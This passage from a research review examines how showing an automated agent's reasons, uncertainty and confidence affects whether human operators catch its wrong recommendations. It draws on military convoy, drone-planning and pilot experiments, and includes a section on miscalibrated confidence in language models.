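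Researchers could separate the effect of a warning's content from the effect of its tone by testing a display that attaches the same vague caution to every plan, such as "conditions may change." If trust rose as much as it did with specific warnings but correct rejections did not, the content of the specific warnings would be improving decisions, and their cautious tone would be raising the trust ratings.

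### How far the results apply to catching wrong advice

The experiments are good evidence that a fuller display can help people catch a wrong plan when they have information the agent lacks. Most of this evidence comes from Mercado and colleagues, whose experiment has clear figures for correct rejections. These errors matter in military work because a commander's priorities can change faster than anyone updates the software. They are also the errors that a display of the agent's reasons can best reveal, because the operator can compare what the agent considered with the information in the messages.

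The facts on the screen were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. If the display gave speed as the reason for choosing a drone, that drone was fast. Because the agent never supported a recommendation with false information, the study did not measure how well participants would have caught such an error.

The agent was also wrong unusually often, which encourages operators to check its plans, and checking would be less useful with a better agent. Suppose an operator still accepted 89 per cent of correct plans and rejected 81 per cent of wrong ones, as with the fullest display, but the agent was right 95 times in 100. The operator would reject about four of the five wrong plans but also about ten correct ones, and so would make more mistakes than someone who approved everything. At those rates, checking reduces mistakes only if the agent is right less than about 88 per cent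 of the time.

Checking could still be worthwhile above that point if accepting a bad plan loses a vehicle and rejecting a good one wastes only a few minutes. Operators would probably reject fewer of the better agent's plans, and so accept more of both the good and the bad ones. The experiments do not show how many more.

Training could matter just as much. The students in the IMPACT experiments had about an hour of it, and some of the "reasons" on their screens were basic facts about the equipment. A crew that had worked with Hawk for a month would already know it was the fastest drone. With a bare map, they might do much better than the students did, which would leave less for the fuller displays to improve. They could still use information that changes from one mission to the next, such as how much weight the agent is giving to time, or its assumption that the search will be short.

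## When added reasons lead operators to accept wrong advice

Suppose an agent recommends that a convoy leave the main road because of a possible roadside bomb. An operator who has just heard from the commander that the road is clear can check the agent's reason against that report, spot the mistake, and reject the detour. But an operator who is busy watching camera feeds may notice only that the reason sounds sensible, and accept the detour without checking.

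Participants in the IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues evidently did check the advice, because fuller displays helped them reject more wrong plans. Other experiments have found no such gain, and one found a loss. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and co-workers in which transparency made human-machine teams more accurate but also made people more dependent on the automation. Both can happen at once when the automation is usually right.

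### A detour with a reason attached

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with RoboLeader, the Army's planning agent. Each had 60 participants, who were recruited through a university and averaged about 21 years old. They rode in a simulated crewed vehicle and supervised a convoy that also included a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle.

Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader recommended a detour six times in each mission, and two of the six were wrong. Messages from a commander made clear whether a threat on the main route was real or had passed, so participants could make every decision correctly without the agent. They also had to watch for hostile targets and answer questions about the situation.

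In the one-route experiment, the map showed possible threats on the convoy's current route but nothing about the alternative. Twenty participants saw only the recommendation to change route. Another 20 also saw the reason, such as a possible bomb. The remaining 20 saw both, plus how many hours ago the agent had received the report. The d′ and c values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages.

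| | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct detours rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Bias (c) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving a reason cut the number of wrong detours participants accepted by about two-thirds (p = .001), and they did not reject significantly more correct ones. Adding the report's age reversed most of that reduction (p = .016). Eight participants accepted every wrong detour, and six of them had seen no reasons.

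Wright and colleagues treat wrong acceptances as a sign of complacency, but some may have reflected caution. The researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so anyone unsure about a bomb had little to lose by taking the detour. A real convoy would lose time and fuel on a detour, and might miss a rendezvous.

Participants who saw the reason alone made the best decisions but trusted the agent least. Their trust was significantly lower than that of participants who also saw the report's age (p = .029), though not significantly lower than that of participants who saw no reasons. They also rated the agent as less usable than the other two groups did. Their scepticism was reasonable, since the agent was wrong one time in three. A designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the display with the report's age, and users would have accepted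 more than twice as many wrong detours as with the reason alone.

### The age of the report

The researchers added the age of the agent's information to encourage participants to question that information. They explained what the number meant but not how to use it, which is hard to work out because fog will often clear in four hours but a bomb may still be there. Wright and colleagues think the number created ambiguity, and that participants who did not know how to interpret it deferred to the agent.

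They also suggest that participants had too much information, but the evidence for this is weaker. The extra item was only a few characters long, and overall workload ratings did not rise. Participants who saw the age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, and they answered questions about their surroundings better. The researchers suspect that these participants had disengaged from the route decisions and were paying more attention to other tasks. That would explain the results, but then it seems more likely that they had stopped checking than that they were struggling to keep up.

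The number may also have misled participants. The commander's messages already established whether a threat was real, so knowing the age of the agent's report could not help participants decide correctly. A report marked as one hour old might even make a threat look current after the commander had said it was gone.

Researchers could test the ambiguity explanation by giving some participants a rule, such as ignoring fog reports more than two hours old but always checking bomb reports against the commander's messages. If only those participants accepted wrong advice less often, the missing instructions would be the cause, but if they still accepted it often, the extra item itself would be the more likely cause.

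### Information about both routes

In the two-route experiment, the map also showed possible threats on the alternative route, so RoboLeader gave longer reasons. It listed every event and its weight, for example high for a possible bomb, medium for a possible sniper and low for dense fog. As before, a third group also saw the age of each report.

Participants accepted an average of 1.0 wrong detours out of six with no reasons, 0.9 with reasons, and 1.5 with reasons and ages. None of these differences was significant. Participants without reasons had accepted many more in the one-route experiment, at 3.25. Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even when the agent gives no reasons.

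The number of correct detours that participants rejected suggests a less favourable interpretation. Those without reasons rejected about one in 12 in the one-route experiment and between three and four in 12 in the two-route experiment. Their d′ was about 1.4 and 1.5 respectively, while c rose from −0.8 to 0.2. They were much more willing to refuse a detour in the two-route experiment but hardly any better at telling a good one from a bad one.

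Participants who were given reasons had a lower d′ in the two-route experiment, about 1.5 compared with 2.2. One likely cause is that they had to weigh several events on two roads and could no longer check one reason against one message. All three groups averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, while approving every detour would have produced 12. These comparisons involve separate groups doing somewhat different tasks, so small differences mean little.

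Participants' attitudes to automation also seemed to matter. Before the missions, they completed a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency. Among participants who saw reasons, high scorers rejected fewer wrong detours than low scorers (p = .044 with reasons alone, p = .015 with reasons and ages). Among those who saw no reasons, high and low scorers did not differ.

This suggests that reasons might help sceptical operators and make the rest less vigilant, but the evidence is weak. A direct test did not show that the gap depended on the display, and only five of the 20 participants who saw reasons without ages had low scores. Questionnaire scores had not predicted correct rejections in the one-route experiment either.

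The high scorers also rejected more correct detours and rated the agent as less trustworthy, so they don't seem especially trusting. They may have found the task harder. Participants with less working memory accepted more wrong detours across the whole experiment, which also suggests that combining the information was difficult.

### Displays that repeat the agent's mistakes

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied similar problems in a series of experiments with students. Australian defence specialists advised them on the design of some of the displays. Participants choose between two unmanned vehicles for a mission. The screen shows how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use, how easily others could detect it, and how important each factor is. Participants also have to allow for conditions along each path, such as traffic or a thunderstorm.

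In several of these experiments, the agent makes mistakes by leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect. For example, it might add 10 minutes to a drone's journey for a storm that will really add 14. A fuller display shows the drone's total travel time as a bar on a chart, and may also show the 10 minutes that the agent added, but both figures are wrong. A participant who compares the recommendation with the chart may find that they agree, because both come from the same faulty calculation, so the participant has to go back to the map to catch the mistake.

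The worst result for transparency comes from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and co-workers on managing unmanned vehicles. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency increased participants' bias towards agreeing with the agent, and they rejected fewer wrong recommendations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, also fell.

Two later studies by Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and co-workers, published in 2023 and 2024, had better results. With fuller displays, participants became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice. They improved less at rejecting wrong advice and became more inclined to agree overall. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* draws on the group's earlier experiments to estimate the usual gain in accuracy at 0.43 standard deviations. That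 gain is worthwhile, but the figure overstates the benefit for a commander who mainly wants operators to catch errors.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, measured checking directly by letting participants verify the agent's advice with a calculator. Each use cost them money. Some decisions carried a larger financial risk than others.

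When risk was high, participants used the calculator more and were more likely to reject wrong advice, though they reported a higher workload. A more transparent display made them use the calculator less without making their decisions more accurate. It also removed the extra time they spent on risky decisions.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if the display gave participants the same information as the calculator without the effort of using it, and the unchanged accuracy is consistent with this. But a calculator gives an independent answer, whereas a display of the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. Reduced checking would do more harm than good if the agent had a fault that only the calculator could reveal.

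The effect of risk is more encouraging. If a small sum of money made students check more carefully, a crew with lives at stake might too, provided they had time.

### A reliable agent gets less checking

Operators are also less likely to check a highly reliable system. According to theories of how people supervise machines, this is sensible, because people look at information only when it seems worth the effort. But it makes the rare error more likely to go unnoticed.

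*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a better display could prevent this. The researchers assigned 193 participants to an agent that gave correct advice in either 65 or 90 per cent of 120 missions. They told participants it was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" without giving the figures. A medium display showed the agent's final scores for each vehicle, and a fuller display also showed how it had calculated them.

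The fuller display solved one of the two problems. With the medium display, participants had fewer hits when the agent was less reliable, but with the fuller display, reliability made no significant difference. A hit required participants to accept the correct plan and also judge correctly whether the agent's supporting information was accurate, so those who approved a plan without reading it could earn a hit only by guessing well. This is therefore good evidence that showing the calculation can stop people from dismissing a mediocre agent when it is right.

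The fuller display did not help participants catch the errors of a highly reliable agent. They rejected 65 per cent of that agent's wrong plans with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the medium one. With the less reliable agent and the fuller display, they rejected 76 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues think that people who expected the agent to be right did not examine the extra information closely. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not rule out that participants had looked at the information and failed to understand it.

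The drop from 76 to 65 per cent is less certain than the improvement in hits. The overall analysis found no significant effect of reliability, transparency or their combination on correct rejections, and the drop appeared only in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The highly reliable agent also made at most 12 wrong recommendations per person, so one extra missed error could lower a participant's score by eight percentage points or more.

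### Information without a recommendation

If people stop checking because the agent has already given them an answer, showing the information without the answer might help. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Participants saw no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount. Each completed 60 missions in which the system recommended a vehicle and 60 without a recommendation. The system's recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time.

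The researchers expected extra information to help most when participants had to find the answer themselves, but it seemed to help only when they also received a recommendation. Participants given both chose the right vehicle in 91 per cent of missions, significantly more often than those given only the recommendation. Participants given extra information but no recommendation were right 86 per cent of the time, no better than those given neither.

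The contrast is only suggestive, because the effect of the information did not differ significantly between the two kinds of mission. The results are evidence against removing recommendations to reduce overreliance. Participants were right more often with a recommendation (89 per cent) than without one (85 per cent), and those who also had extra information did better than if they had accepted every recommendation.

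There was some sign that a recommendation reduces scrutiny. After each choice, participants had to say whether the system's information had been accurate. They were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one (p = .04). This difference is too small to explain much overreliance. But being asked reminded participants to check, and they received feedback on every answer. Operators who are not asked about accuracy might check much less, and a recommendation might then make more difference.

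A more explicit reminder did not help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), when participants' trust in the agent was inappropriate, some received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make them more accurate. A more transparent display improved accuracy with or without the feedback, and the feedback did not increase that benefit.

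One possible reason is that the reminder to check didn't specify what to check. An operator told to be careful still has to find the one wrong number among several plausible ones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, labels showing the agent's confidence changed how often participants agreed with it but did not make them more accurate overall.

### Why the results differ

The best explanation for the conflicting results is that participants had different information to check the agent against. In the IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues and in the one-route convoy experiment, they had messages that could contradict the agent's reason. When RoboLeader gave a possible bomb as its reason, participants knew which of the commander's messages to recall. In the Australian experiments by Gegoff and colleagues, participants had the same figures as the agent, so they could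 find a mistake only by redoing part of its calculation. A stated reason probably helps most when it names something the operator knows more about than the agent does. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, and none of these experiments isolated the effect of this difference.

Reliability probably also matters, since the IMPACT agent and RoboLeader were both wrong often enough to encourage operators to check their advice. But reliability cannot be the whole explanation, because RoboLeader was equally unreliable in the two-route experiment, where reasons made no significant difference.

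Ambiguity can explain why showing the report's age did harm in the one-route experiment. Participants who read "four hours old" had to work out whether to doubt anything, whereas Mercado and colleagues' participants, warned that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, could tell which part of the plan to doubt. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the missed errors in the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where the fuller display showed exactly which conditions the agent had included and what it had added or subtracted for each.

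Lack of time explains little of why operators accepted wrong advice in these experiments. RoboLeader's users had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which the simulation paused until they decided. In the 2023 experiment, participants had 60 seconds for each mission and averaged 18 seconds on correct decisions with the medium display and 13.5 with the fuller one. Most could have gone back to the map before accepting a bad plan. Operators would have less chance to do so if their convoy kept moving while the recommendation was on the screen.

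## Displaying uncertainty and confidence

An operator who has time to check only some of an agent's recommendations needs to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. The agent can help by showing its doubts, but it can have doubts about different things. Suppose it recommends sending a drone rather than a boat to look for a missing patrol craft. The screen could show:

- doubt about an input: "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed"
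- doubt about a predicted outcome: "The drone will arrive between 14:05 and 14:25"
- confidence in the advice: "80 per cent likely that the drone is the better choice"

The fog warning shows the operator what to find out, perhaps by calling a patrol on the coast. The range of arrival times helps the operator decide whether to keep a second vehicle ready. The 80 per cent figure suggests how carefully to check the recommendation, but not which part of it to check.

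An agent can have high confidence in a recommendation even when the outcome is uncertain. For example, if fog would slow two vehicles equally, the agent's estimates of their arrival times might be very uncertain, but it could still be nearly certain which would arrive first.

The SAT model includes the likelihood of error in Level 3, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats confidence information as separate from transparency because such information does not explain how the agent reached its advice. Participants made the best choices between vehicle plans with the +U displays, but these displays brought no further gain for the squad robot. The displays showed uncertainty about inputs and outcomes, so the studies did not test how people use an agent's confidence in its own advice.

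### Numbers, pictures and words

Designers also have to choose a format. For a resupply robot due at 14:20, the options include these:

| Format | What the operator might see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "95% likely to arrive on time" | People misjudge values near 0 and 100 |
| Frequency | "19 of 20 trips like this arrived on time" | The operator may not know which trips count as similar |
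| Range | "Arrival 14:05 to 14:25" | The operator may not know how often arrivals fall outside it |
| Colour | An amber arrival time | One colour covers many probabilities |
| Blur or opacity | A faint robot icon | Faintness could mean something else |
| Words | "Very likely to arrive on time" | People attach different probabilities to the same words |

Chen and colleagues use odds to illustrate the problem with percentages. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. In some of the studies the team reviewed, frequencies helped people reason about probability, but in others people made the same mistakes as before.

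Numbers are not clearly better than words for conveying uncertainty. Cha and colleagues cite experiments in which people given numerical probabilities made no better decisions, and sometimes worse ones, than people given phrases such as "somewhat likely". Bisantz concluded that people sort uncertainty into a few categories whatever the format.

Displays that show uncertainty graphically have had better results. In a 2002 experiment, Finger and Bisantz asked people to identify icons as hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove), and degraded the icons to show uncertainty. Participants who saw only the degraded icons did better than those who also saw probabilities. In another study that Cha and colleagues describe, Riveiro and co-workers showed uncertainty about an aircraft's position as a red circle and uncertainty about sensor data as the thickness of a yellow line. Users who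 saw these markings needed significantly fewer attempts to identify threats than those who didn't.

Users still have to learn what each marking means, which gets harder as a display encodes more information. One team combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues thought users would struggle to remember all the combinations and might confuse two icons that differed in one detail.

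### The Army's advice on showing uncertainty

Chen and colleagues found the research "anything but clear" in 2014, but drew four recommendations from it:

- Consider ranges or confidence limits instead of numerical probabilities.
- Use graphics to show which of several things is more uncertain.
- In military settings, state the chance of mission success and not the chance of failure.
- Train users to interpret predictions and uncertainty, especially extreme values.

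The advice to display a plan's chance of success rather than its chance of failure rests on research into loss aversion. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss but choose the safe option when the same decision is described in terms of gains. A commander told that a plan has a 20 per cent chance of failure may therefore choose differently from one told that it has an 80 per cent chance of success. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people process information about losses less effectively.

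These findings show that wording affects how much risk people take, but not that success wording helps them choose the right plan. The advice also conflicts with the concern about extreme values. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but the improvement is obvious when it is shown as a fall in failures from five in 100 to one. Showing both figures would take little space and would not favour either reading.

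Bass and co-workers' 2013 study of automated air traffic control gives some support to the preference for ranges. Graphics showing the limits of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than the system's single probability, even when the system also explained the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

Later experiments give reason to doubt that format matters much. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to sort images of a fictional mineral by whether they contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid, which was right 93 per cent of the time, showed its judgment first. For 40 participants it also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", while another 37 saw only the colour.

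The number made no credible difference. Both groups were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and about 90 per cent with the aid, so they would have done better by copying it. A third group of 36, who saw the numbers and also earned points for correct answers, did no better. If d′ is about 2 for a person and 3 for the aid, the ideal way of combining their independent judgments gives:

d′ of the team = √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6

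That corresponds to about 96 per cent correct. To reach that level, participants would have had to follow the aid when its number was high and rely more on their own eyes when it was low.

Participants may not have known what 2.14 meant, since the instructions said only that a higher number made the aid more likely to be right. But Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, also tested likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, and words combined with a graphic. Performance was similar with every format and well below ideal. Sorting dots is very different from planning a mission, but the result is evidence that a better format alone won't solve the problem.

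### Pilots with ice on the aircraft

Confidence information has helped some professionals. The experiment that showed this followed a study of 27 pilots, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. In that study, accurate advice helped pilots handle ice on the aircraft, but inaccurate advice made them perform worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was particularly large when the display told them what to do instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

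McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave a similar aid to 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence, which it updated continually. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

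In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, many pilots made it a rule to reject any advice the aid gave with low confidence. The aid was right on 89 per cent of high-confidence trials but only 25 per cent of low-confidence ones, so pilots who followed the rule avoided three errors for each correct recommendation they rejected.

In their 2014 study of target classification, Helldin and colleagues gave fighter pilots three displays. The first described each object in text. The second added an automated aid's suggestion of what the object was, and the third also graphed the sensor values behind the suggestion, including uncertain past values. With the third display, pilots classified the most targets correctly and trusted the aid most, but they also reported a slightly higher workload. They took longer with either the second or third display than with text alone.

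The third display added both sensor values and their uncertainty, so the gain may not have come from showing uncertainty. The pilots felt no more confident in their decisions, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the improvement. Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, reports a similar mix of benefits and possible drawbacks across several kinds of work.

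### When to reject doubtful advice and when to check it

The icing pilots' rule would do harm with a better agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between a right option and a wrong one. It is "highly" confident in 60 and correct in 51 of those (85 per cent). It is "somewhat" confident in the other 40 and correct in 24 of those (60 per cent).

| What the operator does | Correct when "highly" confident, out of 60 | Correct when "somewhat" confident, out of 40 | Total correct |
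|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Rejects every "somewhat" recommendation | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Checks every "somewhat" recommendation and is right 90% of the time | 51 | 36 | 87 |

When an operator has two options, rejecting every doubtful recommendation helps only if those recommendations are wrong more than half the time. If there are more than two options, the operator still has to find the right alternative after rejecting a recommendation.

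Checking doubtful advice helps if the operator's own judgment is right more often than the advice, which here means more than 60 per cent of the time. An operator who glances at a map for two seconds and is right 55 per cent of the time would do better to accept the advice.

### Confidence labels in 200 missions

Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) tested labels like these on 131 students, who chose between two unmanned vehicles in 200 missions. The agent's recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 students, the agent also labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers explained that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly" confident recommendations were correct, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat" confident ones.

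Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one that showed the agent's calculations. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether they and the agent had been right. In a tenth of the missions where the agent was right, the fuller display contained a harmless error, so that students could not simply reject every plan with a mistake in it.

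Among students without labels, the fuller display raised hits from 85 to 91 per cent and d′ from 1.79 to 2.18, but correct rejections hardly moved, from 72 to 73 per cent. The labels changed what students did from one mission to the next but brought no overall gain:

| | Group without labels | Group with labels | "Somewhat" confident missions | "Highly" confident missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
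| Correct rejections | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |

Students noticed the confidence labels. When the agent was only "somewhat" confident, they took longer, accepted less of its correct advice and caught more of its errors. They became more reluctant to agree, but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat" label would prompt students to study the fuller display when they most needed it, but they found no sign that the label and the display worked better together.

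The students did not follow the icing pilots' rule. On "somewhat" missions, about 82 per cent of their decisions were correct, compared with 60 per cent if they had accepted everything and 40 per cent if they had rejected everything. On "highly" missions, about 88 per cent were correct, compared with 90 per cent if they had accepted everything.

A bias of about −0.22 on "somewhat" missions and −1.2 on "highly" ones would produce the most correct decisions. If both kinds of error matter equally, the students' bias was therefore almost ideal for "somewhat" recommendations, but they were too sceptical of "highly" ones. These figures are rough because each student saw only ten wrong recommendations with the "highly" label.

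The labels also could have helped only a little. Students chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time in practice missions without the agent. A student who accepted every "highly" recommendation and worked out the rest with 83 per cent accuracy would score about 86 or 87 per cent, and the group that saw the labels scored 85. The labels would have been more valuable if students had checked the other recommendations more accurately, as in the example with 90 per cent accuracy.

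The students also had no other task, so they could check every mission. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may matter more to busy people, because participants in the studies where graded alarms helped had a second task. A graded alarm might read "potentially too high" as well as "too high". However, Tatasciore and colleagues count a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk as showing a benefit, while Bartlett and McCarley list it among those that did not find one.

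### An agent that misjudges its own advice

The researchers controlled how often each label was right, but a working agent has to estimate this itself. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the recommendations it rates at 80 per cent are correct.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example is still right in 75 decisions out of 100, but its labels are misleading. It is correct in only 39 of the 60 "highly" confident decisions (65 per cent) and in 36 of the 40 "somewhat" confident ones (90 per cent). An operator who checks all the "somewhat" decisions with 90 per cent accuracy will again get 36 of them right. Adding the 39 correct "highly" confident decisions gives a total of 75, the same as if the operator had checked nothing. The operator also accepts 21 wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident".

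If the labels were merely uninformative, so that the agent was right 75 per cent of the time with either one, checking the 40 "somewhat" decisions would give 81 correct, the same as checking any 40 at random. So of the 12 extra correct decisions in the original example, six came from the additional checking and six from knowing which decisions to check.

Good calibration alone would not provide those six. An agent that was 75 per cent confident in every recommendation, and right 75 per cent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but would give the operator no way to choose between them. An agent also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

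Displaying confidence is especially risky when the agent is missing information. An agent that never received the commander's new orders may report high confidence in a plan that suits the old ones. The operator is then less likely to check the plan and find the mistake, much as students in the 2024 experiment caught fewer of the wrong plans that were labelled "highly" confident.

### Confidence stated by language models

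An agent built on a language model can report its confidence in words or as a percentage, but recent research gives good reasons not to pass that report straight to an operator. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests of small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) trained to follow instructions. When asked for a percentage, they gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were correct, so an operator could not use the figure to decide what to check.

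A language model assigns probabilities to the words it could produce next, and these may be more informative than the confidence it states. In the same work, a measure of the spread of these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) favours such measures because they do not depend on a model's ability to report its own uncertainty. However, *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that users often cannot access the underlying scores, and proposes training models to state their confidence more accurately. It criticises earlier training methods for giving every question in a category the same confidence value. Like an aid's overall reliability, such a value does not show which answers to doubt.

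*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the exaggeration to a small set of components inside the models it studied. These components raised stated confidence whether or not the answer was correct, and altering just ten of them greatly improved calibration. Further training after a model's initial training, including on people's preferences, may make the problem worse. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking a model to act as an expert also inflated its confidence. Telling a planning agent to act as an experienced logistics officer might therefore make it sound surer without improving its plans.

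*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that users rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language. It also cites research in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty, so admitting some doubt does not necessarily make users more cautious.

Most of this work concerns models answering questions, and the near-constant confidence appeared in models far smaller than today's leading ones, so these results cannot show how badly calibrated a particular military planning agent would be. Developers could find out by running the agent through many simulated missions and counting how often it was right at each level of confidence. They could then adjust the confidence labels to match. They would have to repeat the count for new conditions, because labels that were accurate in clear weather might not be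 in fog.

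## Workload and decision time across studies

Every reason, forecast or confidence label on a display takes time to read, but it can also save time because the operator no longer has to work out that information from the map.

Suppose the operator guarding the base needs 12 seconds to work out why the agent chose the long road, but only three to read "short road closed". Reading that line saves nine seconds for an operator who would have investigated anyway and adds three for one who would have approved the plan without looking. If operators always read the line, it saves time on average only when they would otherwise have investigated more than one plan in four. But it also gives an operator who would not have investigated a chance to notice that the road is open, so a slower decision may be a better one.

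Displays save more work when they do arithmetic for the user. In the University of Western Australia's vehicle task, students with the basic display have to adjust each vehicle's travel time and other scores for up to three relevant conditions, such as rain. The fuller display makes these adjustments and outlines the better score in green. How much work this saves depends on how the mission weights each factor. If travel time counts for 80 per cent of the decision, students need to compare little else, but if two factors count for 45 per cent each, they have to work out both.

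Extra detail can also take longer to process or distract people from critical information, according to studies cited in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020). In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the Western Australian researchers report unpublished data in which the fuller display improved accuracy more for people who were better at ignoring irrelevant information. Using the display evidently takes some effort, even when it saves effort elsewhere.

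### What the reviews found

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* reports that several researchers accept a trade-off in which more transparency increases trust but also workload. Reviews of the experiments have mostly not found the increase in workload.

Bhaskara covered five studies in 2017. Three measured workload with questionnaires and found no difference between displays. Three measured response time, and only one, by Wright and co-workers, found a delay. Participants in that study chose routes for a simulated team of foot soldiers and a robot, trying to use as little battery and fuel as possible. The basic display coloured each route by how much energy or time it would take. A second display added the agent's reasons, and a third also predicted how each choice would affect resources for the whole mission.

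Participants with either of the fuller displays spent longer at each checkpoint than those with the basic one, but the extra reading time led them to use less fuel. Adding predictions to the reasons seems to have reduced that saving, since participants who saw both used more fuel than those who saw only reasons. Battery use did not differ between the three groups.

Bhaskara concluded that too much information may overwhelm operators. That could explain why the fullest displays did not always produce the best decisions, but none of the workload ratings rose, so they don't support this explanation. Stowers and colleagues later reported slower decisions with +U, so the evidence on response times is less settled than the review suggested.

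The 2022 review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir used PRISMA, a standard method for searching the literature systematically and documenting which studies to include. They found 17 experiments in safety-critical fields. In some, people responded to an agent's proposals. In others they supervised agents, or only monitored them. The findings differed by outcome:

- Situation awareness tended to improve when people responded to proposals or supervised agents.
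- Performance tended to improve in the same tasks, although more information did not always mean better performance.
- Workload did not rise in those tasks.

Results also varied with the type of agent and with how closely designers built the new information into the main display. The favourable conclusion does not apply to people who only monitor an agent, which was the main task in the squad-robot studies.

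*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) lists five experiments in which fuller displays did not improve accuracy, and adds that no study found a significant fall. That is not true of the field as a whole, because participants in the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and co-workers became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Bhaskara and co-workers reached a similar conclusion to the 2022 review in a second Australian review, published in 2020. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites both reviews as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort.

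In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation that includes this experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and performance but none on workload.

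### Two meta-analyses with different verdicts

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects in different studies, where a review like Bhaskara's describes them one by one. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published one in 2023. Short, whose thesis Wickens co-advised, gives these effect sizes, which are presumably in standard deviations:

| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | When the automation failed |
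|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

An overall fall in errors of almost one standard deviation is very large, more than twice the 0.43 that the Western Australian group expected from its earlier experiments. But the benefit was less than half as large when the automation failed, which was also when transparency increased dependence the most. It is odd that people could depend more on failing automation and still make fewer errors. Perhaps the two figures came from different studies, or people depended on the parts of the system that still worked.

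Reliability may also change the effect of transparency. Short describes four earlier experiments that varied both, and two of the four found that the effect of one depended on the other. In Short's own experiments, 208 and then 163 people used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school. The forecasts were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and some came with the raw data behind them. Short found signs that the data helped most with the less reliable forecasts, but describes these only as trends.

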